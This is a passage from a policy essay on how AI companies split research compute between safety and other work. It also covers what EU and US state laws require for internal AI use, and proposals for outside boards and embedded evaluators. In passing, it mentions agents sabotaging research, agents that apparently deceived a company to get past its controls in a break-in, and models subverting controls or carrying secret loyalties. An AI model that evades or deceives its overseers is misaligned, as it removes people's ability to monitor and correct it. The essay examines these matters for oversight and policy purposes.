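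The meaning of a word like "research" can vary just as much. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used only 50 to 60% of its compute for all research and development, and the rest to serve users. Chen's statement fits those estimates if he counted nearly all research as long-term and foundational, or if "our compute" meant only research compute. OpenAI could have settled the argument by defining these terms and publishing a table of how it divided its compute.

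### Staff time, and compute on the move

OpenAI reported that its documented safety and alignment workweeks rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. That growth rate doesn't show what share of the documented workweeks went to safety. If safety had 5% of them in January and the total grew by 20%, its share in September was about 7.4%. If the total also grew by 77%, the share was still 5%. Some of the growth could also come from better records, since a team that starts logging its hours properly will appear to work more.

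Counting workweeks also leaves out the agents' work. Suppose safety researchers account for ten of every 100 human workdays but run 5% of the agents. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday, those 100 days come with 310 agent-workdays, of which safety gets 15.5. Safety's share of the combined total is 25.5 out of 410, or about 6%, instead of 10%. The 6% is rough because agent time and human time aren't equivalent. Still, a company could hire many safety researchers while giving most of its automated researchers to other teams.

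Anthropic's figures have the opposite gap, covering compute but not people. Business Today notes Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Readers therefore can't use the two companies' figures to tell which one puts a larger share of its effort into safety.

OpenAI's September account gives the best published view of compute moving between models. On 7 August, after finding early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

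Let *a* be the Astra-class compute before the restriction and *b* the compute for other models. Then

0.172*b* = 0.85 × 0.592*a*,

so *b* was about 2.9 times *a*. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the compute in this work before 7 August and about 11% a week later, while the total fell by only about 2%.

So the restriction mostly moved research to other models instead of stopping it. OpenAI expects this to happen whenever it adds controls, because compute is valuable and researchers will find another use for it. It cites anecdotal reports that researchers did so in August, which suggests that many people made small decisions about the freed compute. But the percentages are for classes of model, so readers can't tell whether the new work was about safety, coding or something else.

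### Measures that companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences. It rates each measure on how feasible it would be to collect and how sensitive the information is. Five relate to research allocation.

| Measure | What it covers | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
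| Distribution of compute | Compute for each stage of training, for evaluations, for experiments, for agents used internally and for customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on activities such as writing code or reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
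| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to decisions on research priorities, training runs and compute | Low to moderate | High |

The distribution of compute matters most here. Chan and colleagues think measuring it is fairly feasible because companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan ahead. A large training run, for instance, needs months of preparation and its own reserved hardware. Sorting the uses into categories is the hard part. They suggest software that labels each job when somebody submits it to the cluster, and a second classifier that reads the logs of internal agents.

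Chan and colleagues' categories would show whether a company was moving compute from customers to its own automated researchers, but not what those researchers were working on. A vaccine project and a project to build a better coding model both use experiments and internal agents, so a company could switch from one to the other without changing any line of the table. Chan and colleagues wanted to measure automation, so a report on the research agenda needs a second set of categories for research subjects.

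The measure of high-stakes decisions comes closest to showing who is steering. Whenever a company decided on a major training run or divided compute among teams, the people involved would fill in a short survey. They would report, for example, whether an AI system proposed the options, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. This could reveal influence that OpenAI's token counts miss, but Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey would also need a question about which person had the final say.

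### Mandatory reports on recursive self-improvement

In September, OpenAI said that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and it repeated the call in November. It promised to keep publishing in the meantime, while balancing openness against security and commercial secrecy. Fortune (2026) called the September account "unusually granular", which is fair by the industry's standards.

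A legal duty to report would fix one weakness of voluntary reports. A company that publishes a disappointing number may attract criticism that competitors who publish nothing avoid, and it can then stop publishing. If every company has to report, critics have less reason to single out the one that was honest first. OpenAI also has an interest in such a duty, because it already collects this information and its competitors might have to start.

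But OpenAI's proposal concerns how quickly AI is improving AI. A company could report its agents' running time and success rates in full without disclosing how much compute it gave to medicine, cyber defence or weapons, so the public would learn very little about the order in which it was developing technologies.

### Other technologies, approvals and refusals

Anthropic's 6% is a share of AI research and development, so it can't be used to tell how much effort the company spends on other sciences. A table that only divided AI research into safety and everything else wouldn't show which mathematical problems OpenAI chose to work on, such as Navier–Stokes. As automated researchers get better at biology or materials science, the figures could leave out a growing share of the research agenda.

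The figures also don't show who approved a shift. If safety's share fell from 6% to 3%, the board might have voted for it, the chief executive might have ordered it, or a hundred researchers might have submitted larger jobs for other projects. Reversing the change would take different steps in each case. For the Superalignment team, outsiders know the names of some of those involved only because insiders talked to a journalist.

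Refusals are even harder to see, because a project that leaders refused would be missing from a table of compute use, just like one that nobody proposed. Bachrach and Baratz described this hidden kind of power. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for compute credits. People close to the company said that researchers outside the language-model teams often had their requests turned down or received too little to test their ideas.

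A list of refusals would help, but it would miss cases where a researcher expected a "no" and proposed something else. Kahn's sources thought that Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had been the only person on it with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. After he left, a sensible colleague might have stopped asking for compute.

### What a useful report would contain

OpenAI already divides compute every quarter, so a quarterly report would fit at least one company's schedule. The table below is an invented example. The refused column shows the compute requested for each area but not granted, as a percentage of the company's research compute.

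| Research area | Compute last quarter | Compute this quarter | Staff time this quarter | Compute refused | Who approved the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and general models | 70% | 74% | 55% | 3% | Chief executive |
| Plainly safety | 6% | 5% | 15% | 4% | Head of research |
| Mixed safety and product | 10% | 10% | 14% | 1% | No change |
| Medicine | 8% | 5% | 10% | 6% | Chief executive |
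| Cyber defence | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0% | No change |

A reader can learn from this that the chief executive moved three percentage points of compute from medicine to coding, although the medical researchers had asked for 11% of the total. Safety received between 5% and 15% of the compute, depending on how the mixed work is counted, and between 15% and 29% of staff time. The zero for cyber defence could mean either that the team got everything it wanted or that it had given up asking.

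The report would also need to state the total amount of compute. If the company's research compute doubled from 100 units to 200 during the quarter, medicine's compute rose from eight units to ten even though its share fell from 8% to 5%. Totals matter even more for dangerous research, because the same 5% share could be tolerable one year and alarming the next. In the earlier arrival-time model, a weapon with that share arrives after the defence when total effort is a million researcher-years a year, but before it at ten million.

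Definitions would have to stay the same from one quarter to the next. A company that changed them should recalculate its old figures, as companies do when they change accounting methods. If it had publicly promised a percentage of its resources to some area of research, it should also state in the report what total the percentage is based on, how much is due each year and how much it has delivered so far. OpenAI could have stated its Superalignment promise this way in a few lines.

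### Trade secrets and help to rivals

Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals how much compute a company has compared with its competitors and how productive its research is. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Even a few percentages can reveal more than they seem to, as the calculation about Astra shows.

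Publishing could also help rivals choose what to work on. If a leading company tripled its compute for one kind of research, competitors might conclude that the research was working and pursue it too. The rumour about Navier–Stokes had roughly this effect on OpenAI. If the technology were dangerous, publishing the compute figure could do harm even if nobody learned the method.

Broad categories would help with both problems. A competitor would learn very little from "Medicine, 5%" about which disease or method looks promising. Delay would also help, because a six-month-old split is less useful to a rival, but it is also less useful to anyone who might object. If companies published three months after the end of each quarter, the public would learn about a shift made on the first day of a quarter about six months later, which in the arrival-time model can be long enough to finish the weapon.

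Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Published averages would protect companies well and show the industry's direction, but they would be almost useless for holding an agenda-setter responsible because they would hide who made the choice. Suppose five companies of equal size each give 6% of their compute to safety, and one cuts its share to 1%. The published average falls to 5%, and nobody outside can tell whether one company nearly abandoned safety or all five made a small cut.

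Confidential filing is better suited to details that could help a rival or an attacker. A company could immediately tell officials how much research effort it is putting into sensitive fields and publish the broad table later. Voters and customers would then depend on those officials to notice a problem and care about it.

Openness could also ease the problem, raised in *Pacing the Frontier*, that no company wants to slow down alone. If each company could check that its rivals had moved compute away from recursive self-improvement, it would have less to fear from doing the same. OpenAI's finding that freed compute is quickly put to other uses suggests that an agreement to move compute would have to cover its new use as well as its old one.

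### Gaming, and research too small to see

Once people reward a high safety share, companies will have a reason to produce one. They could relabel mixed work as safety research or run large, pointless safety experiments overnight. They could also give the safety team old chips and count each as equal to a new one. The report about the Superalignment team's hardware makes this easy to imagine. Measuring processing power instead of counting chips would prevent it. Chan and colleagues see the opposite incentive for measures of automation, which a company might understate for fear of government intervention.

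Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to mislabel its research. They could read the descriptions of a random sample of computing jobs and check whether they agreed with the company's labels. If the company called 16% of its compute safety work and the auditors would have classified half of the sampled safety jobs as something else, the report could include both views. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators, who are supposed to monitor its compute allocation. Auditors would still have to trust the job descriptions to some extent, unless they had enough access to check them against the code.

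The objection that compute is a poor measure of effort is harder to answer. Wen and colleagues' team of agents made striking progress on an alignment problem for about $18,000, an amount too small to notice in the accounts of a company that spends billions. Adding staff time and agent time to the report would reduce this problem, but neither measures the quality of the ideas. A small team of excellent researchers may do more for safety than a data centre running mediocre experiments.

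This weakness matters most for the research people would most want to know about. If designing a dangerous pathogen took 0.1% of a company's compute, the project would disappear when the company rounded its percentages, and it would fall below a threshold based on size. For a short list of fields, such as biological weapons, companies would instead have to report every project, however small, and those reports would have to be confidential.

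A promise about a share of compute is much easier to check. An auditor would first have had to ask OpenAI what it meant by promising Superalignment 20% of its compute. With access to the company's quarterly compute budgets, the auditor could then have announced in early 2024 whether the team was getting that share, without publishing the number of chips.

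## What does the law require when AI is used only inside the company?

An auditor can check a company's promise about research compute only if the company shares its budgets. Laws in the European Union and several American states now require frontier companies to give officials some information about their internal use of AI, but almost all of that information concerns catastrophic risk.

If a company with 30,000 automated researchers moved 10,000 of them from medicine to military technology and released nothing, would these laws require it to tell anyone outside the company, and could anyone outside object?

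### Why most rules begin at release

Carmakers crash-test cars and toy makers check for choking hazards before selling their products, because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains that AI companies and outside testers had largely done the same, testing each model before its release.

METR objected that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, and agents with goals nobody intended can sabotage the research they are doing. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone uses their results. METR also thought society probably doesn't want "a few individuals" to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. This is close to an objection to secret research agendas.

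A model's release is a convenient trigger for a law because customers, journalists and competitors all notice it. But automated researchers can do a great deal of work without being released, as OpenAI's mathematics model did.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that under all of them, AI systems used only inside a company can escape oversight in some ways.

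One gap in the law is that it is often unclear whether internal use counts. The federal bill would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour) on request. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company that used its automated researchers only internally would not trigger it. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

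The rules also tend to require assessments at fixed moments, while a company can change an internal system every day. Suppose a company treats a 10% gain on some internal test as a material change, and its automated researchers improve by 2% a week. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, no change counts as material, although after 13 weeks the system is 29% better (1.02^13 = 1.29). If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, it has to reassess the system in week five. Both the EU code and the state laws leave much of this judgement to the company.

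The remaining gap is that officials often can't demand information about an internal system until they have shown that the law covers it, which they can't do without that information. Kwon and Casper add that a company's internal choices determine which products exist later and when, so outsiders who see only the products learn about those choices too late to influence them.

### The European Union

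The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this covers internal deployment in the EU, though nobody has tested the boundaries. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". In their view, a system that speeds up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify. An automated researcher built only for medical science might qualify, but a general one that works on both drugs and coding tools probably would not.

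General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025 and mention only models that a company places on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage, a model should also count as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for some purely internal processes, but not models that pose systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale.

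Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. But Kwon and Casper find that for a purely internal model, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as they read Recital 97 to mean, the detailed report should be due for internal models too. A regulator or a court will have to settle whether it is.

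The Act doesn't apply to AI systems insofar as people use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the military example, moving 10,000 automated researchers into weapons work could therefore take that part of the company's research outside the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's law came first. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

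| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives information about internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
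| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company has to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys it in this sense. But SB 53 also places two duties concerning internal use on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

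Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews the risks when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". If the company assesses whether its own use of these models could cause a catastrophe, it must also send the state a summary of the assessment, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have copied both duties.

None of the three laws defines "extensively". Anthropic's 30,000 agents would surely count, but a dozen people trying out a new model on a secret project might not. California lets the company replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one, whereas New York and Illinois require an official to agree. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests, so journalists and voters won't see them.

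The definition of catastrophic risk is the biggest limit on what the states will learn. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" don't count.

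An automated researcher that designs a better conventional missile does none of these things, and a cyber weapon that soldiers operate has human oversight. But medical research often involves the biology needed to make a pathogen. The company could therefore move 10,000 automated researchers from medical research to missile design and have less catastrophic risk to report.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The threshold for reporting is also high. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so SB 53 required OpenAI to report it only if it caused more than $1 billion of damage, or if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

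Fines of $1 million or $3 million are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes and $3 million in under 25. A fine of 3% of turnover under the EU Act would be larger, at roughly $2 billion.

### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires large developers to register, which California does not. Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. If the state counts shares instead of votes, Meta might not have to name Mark Zuckerberg, although he controls the company.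 The registration does not include a description of the company's research.

New York's office can ask for more, though, because the bill allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. An ambitious official might use this to request a breakdown of compute by research area. A company could reply that the law is about catastrophic risk, and that how the company divides its effort between cancer research and coding is outside the office's remit.

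Illinois's law is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

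The audit closes part of the information gap, because an outsider will be able to compare the company's account with its records. But the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and risk reports, and whether it has given senior people the authority to implement its safety rules. The second check is the closest these laws come to covering who is in charge, and it doesn't include who sets the research agenda.

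California has started to set rules for AI auditors, with its governor signing SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes SB 813 as a way for the state to approve such organisations. A company could use one voluntarily, but these accounts mention no duty to hire one and no fine for declining. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), most California bills signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date.

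### Employees who speak up

If officials can't see inside a company, they may have to rely on someone who works there. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter, but not with a director accused in the report. Illinois has adopted very similar rules, while New York's Act has no whistleblower section.

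A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In the military example, the people most likely to notice the change are the medical researchers whose agents have disappeared, and they aren't covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of the law, but the company hasn't broken any law. These rules don't protect someone who simply thinks the company should be curing diseases, or someone who takes the story to a newspaper.

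As in the earlier example, a report is much less likely if ten people might make it than if 300 might. The number could fall that far if only employees with safety jobs dare to speak up. Automation could make a report even less likely, because these laws protect employees, and automated researchers aren't employees.

### Moving a third of the researchers

The table shows the result of the test for each law, assuming the company is large enough for the law to cover it and the military work is lawful.

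| Law | Would the company have to tell anyone outside? | Could anyone outside object? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not about the move. It might have to update a risk report if a model gained new tools or much more compute. | The Commission could object to how the company manages systemic risk, but not to its choice of field. |
| California SB 53 | Only if the company assessed a catastrophic risk from the new work, in which case the state would receive a confidential summary. | Not to the move. The attorney general could sue over a missing report, a false statement or a breach of the company's own framework. |
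| New York RAISE Act | As in California, unless the new office asks for more. | As in California. |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California. From 2028, an auditor might also come across the project. | As in California. The auditor could criticise the company's compliance, but not its research agenda. |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently not. These laws are about who assesses AI systems, and how. | Apparently not. |

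These laws require a company to manage the risk of a catastrophe, but they leave it free to decide which problems its automated researchers work on, in what order and with what share of its compute. Other laws forbid some subjects. American law, for example, makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon. Listed companies also have to tell shareholders about major changes to their business, which might reveal a large defence contract but probably not research done without one.

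The state laws could still enforce a promise that a company made about research allocation. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced today that 20% of its compute would go to controlling superhuman AI while secretly planning to provide 1%, California's attorney general might have a case. The case would be stronger if the promise were in the company's safety framework, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

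But the company could define the 20% vaguely, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment promise. It could also remove the promise from its framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would at least learn of the change soon after it was made.

### What legislators could add

Kwon and Casper consider several remedies without choosing among them. A law could apply once a company's internal systems had used a certain amount of compute. Officials could check that fairly easily, but such a law wouldn't help in the military example, because 10,000 agents use about as much compute on missiles as on medicine. A law could instead require a new assessment whenever a company starts using AI for certain kinds of task. If weapons research were on the list, the company would have to do an assessment when it moved the agents to that work. But officials would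 largely depend on the company to describe the tasks honestly.

Other options include continuous logs that inspectors can read, and reports that contain the underlying test data as well as a summary. Kwon and Casper also discuss stronger penalties, such as fines based on revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing new models until the company's internal use complies. The ban would probably worry a frontier company more than a $1 million fine, but a company with no plans to release new models could ignore the ban.

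Some developers want stricter laws too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, says transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic wants developers to publish regular reports on their overall risks and to have an independent evaluator review those reports. It also wants penalties tied to worldwide revenue, and it opposes a federal law that would override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

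Anthropic would apply these rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would close a loophole in the state laws, under which a company funded by investors that used its automated researchers only internally might never have enough revenue to count as a large developer.

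Anthropic's proposal includes automated research among its four risks because it could amplify the other three, which are biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the main new power the proposal would give the government is to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic says its ideas for making society more resilient to automated research are less developed than those for biology and cyber. Under the proposal, outsiders would learn more about how dangerous a company's internal systems are, but the company could still move its agents from medical research to missile research without anyone else's permission.

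A law that did address the choice of research could start by requiring notice. For example, a company might have to tell an agency within a week whenever it moved more than a tenth of its automated researchers into or out of a listed field. The company would still make the decision, but officials, and perhaps the public, would learn of it while it could still be reversed. If reports were only quarterly, a company with a million researcher-years of effort in the earlier arrival-time model could start on the weapon just after filing one report and be less than two months from finishing it when the next was due.

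### Objections to regulating internal work

Kwon and Casper accept that it is hard to separate research from use when a system does useful work and helps improve its successor at the same time. A broad rule could burden ordinary experiments, and a narrow one would encourage companies to relabel their work. Notices could also pile up quickly, because a company can move a lot of compute between models within a week, as OpenAI did in August 2026. A rule limited to large moves between fields, such as from medicine to weapons, would produce far fewer notices than one covering every change of model or method.

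Companies also have legitimate secrets, and each agency that holds them adds to the risk of a leak. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential information. That is a fair answer if the agency has secure systems and staff who understand what they are reading, but a state emergency office may need years to acquire them.

The political objection seems harder to answer. Officials who can object to a company's research could use that power to favour projects they like, and the defence department's exclusion of Anthropic shows that a government may punish a company for restrictions the government dislikes. Anthropic asks for safeguards against such misuse even for the more limited power it proposes.

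Notice without a veto would reduce this danger, but it matters who receives it. In the military example, the federal government would probably be the customer, so federal officials might learn little from a notice. A state office would be more independent. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and a contract for military research may well require secrecy.

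## Could an outside body share the decision?

Telling a state office that a company has moved its automated researchers does little good if the office can only file the notice. Several proposals would give outsiders a part in the company's decisions. To compare them, suppose the company that moves 10,000 of its 30,000 automated researchers from medicine to military technology will have them design missiles. The proposals differ in whether the outsiders would learn of the move in time, whether they could block it, and who controls the outsiders.

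### Refusing a project and choosing one

If an outside board forbids the missile project, the chief executive can still assign the 10,000 agents to a coding model rather than to medicine. A veto over dangerous work lets the board block a technology, but the executive still chooses among the remaining projects. To share in that choice, the board would need the power to propose an allocation, amend the executive's, or direct some of the compute itself.

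Most proposals give the outside body only a veto, which is a sensible place to start. People who disagree about whether medicine matters more than fusion power may still agree that nobody should design a pathogen. A board can also recognise a dangerous project even if it lacks the expertise to plan a good one.

### A board for AI used inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes two bodies to oversee how a company uses its own most capable models. Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers.

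An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each model before anyone else at the company used it. The team would report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether the company could use the model. If the board approved the model, it would write a policy on who could use it and for what purpose. For example, security researchers might get full access and the sales team none. The company could appoint independent experts to the board. For models that affect national security, officials from selected government agencies could sit on it.

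The board could review daily how staff use the model, audit their permissions, call in other experts and receive automatic alerts when somebody breaks the policy. Stix and colleagues designed these measures to prevent AI systems from escaping control and people from secretly accumulating power. But because the policy specifies what the model may be used for, it could also affect the research agenda. If it allowed agents to work only on medicine and software, the company would have to ask before assigning any to missiles. If it allowed "research" in general, the board might notice the move to missiles in its daily review but would have no clear rule to enforce.

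The proposal borrows from industries in which the US government supervises hazardous products before anyone sells them. A laboratory must register with the federal health department before it can keep Ebola virus, and it needs plans for security, safety and emergencies. A company that wants to test a new chemical with a few customers must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much it will make, how many people it will expose and how long the trial will last. A pesticide maker needs an experimental permit, which limits what it can test.

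A permit for automated researchers could similarly state how many agents may work in each field. But these regulators judge only whether the work is safe, and the EPA doesn't tell a pesticide maker to research fertiliser instead. A company can also use small quantities of a new chemical in research without notifying the EPA, provided it assesses the health risks and warns the people it exposes. It's hard to say what would count as a small quantity of automated research, since Wen and colleagues' nine agents recovered nearly the whole performance gap in five days.

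Stix and colleagues' recommendations are voluntary, so a company could adopt them and later abandon them. They acknowledge in a footnote that an external board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, and they cite the fate of OpenAI's earlier board. They also think the public should receive only a general outline of the arrangements, partly to avoid encouraging a race. If a weak board said nothing about the missiles, few other people could object.

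### Several parties instead of one board

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* favors spreading authority among many people over giving it to one overseer. Its remedies include having developers train AI systems to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or give a model a secret loyalty. Auditors would then search the models, the training data and preferably the training code for secret loyalties.

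Neither remedy would stop the missile project if it were legal. Forethought's separate rule for such projects is that nobody should pursue powerful AI-driven weapons research without substantial government oversight. Companies shouldn't do it alone, and neither should a small group of officials whom no other part of government supervises.

Forethought also wants companies to disclose who uses their AI systems, for what and with how much compute. Many employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties and independent experts would see the details in high-stakes cases, and the public would see a redacted version. If companies reported often enough, all these people would learn about the 10,000 agents in time to object. Forethought recommends strong independent boards as well, and contracts that let a company and a government each veto especially dangerous projects. In the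 missile example, though, the government is probably the customer, so it has little reason to use its veto.

Forethought's researchers also propose sharing AI capabilities so that no single person has exclusive use of them. They would have several government bodies oversee military capabilities, give cyber capabilities first to people who secure critical systems, and share tools for strategy and planning widely. Other parties could then set their own research agendas instead of voting on the company's. A public health agency with access to the same models, for example, could continue the medical research that the company had dropped.

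The agency would also need compute, but perhaps not much. In the earlier arrival-time model, a defence that gets 5% of total research effort takes 10.5 years at the lowest level of effort, 1.5 years at ten times that level, and about seven months at a hundred times. So as research effort grows, an outside body that directs even a small share could ensure that somebody works on neglected protective technologies. Directing that share would not prevent anyone from building the weapon, which by then also needs only a small share, so somebody would still need the power to veto that work.

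One objection to all these remedies is that a leader who wants power will remove them first. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that people who would lose a veto have a reason to defend it. Many leaders might also try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so removing the opportunity may be enough. This reply is reasonable for coups but less reassuring for ordinary research decisions, because legislators and officials are unlikely to unite against a chief executive who moves compute from medicine to coding.

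### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have begun to try one arrangement, embedded evaluators. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators can start work much earlier than most outside testers, who have often received only the final version of a model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

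On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

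Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, whereas METR has six people, who could spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds.

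OpenAI named its first four groups of assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are fairly narrow:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length, where announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Four months, with six people |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
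| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Not announced |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two groups' stays. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives each group the material its task requires, which can include source code, training data and unreleased models.

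The assessors can see less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

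The terms for publishing are somewhat better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

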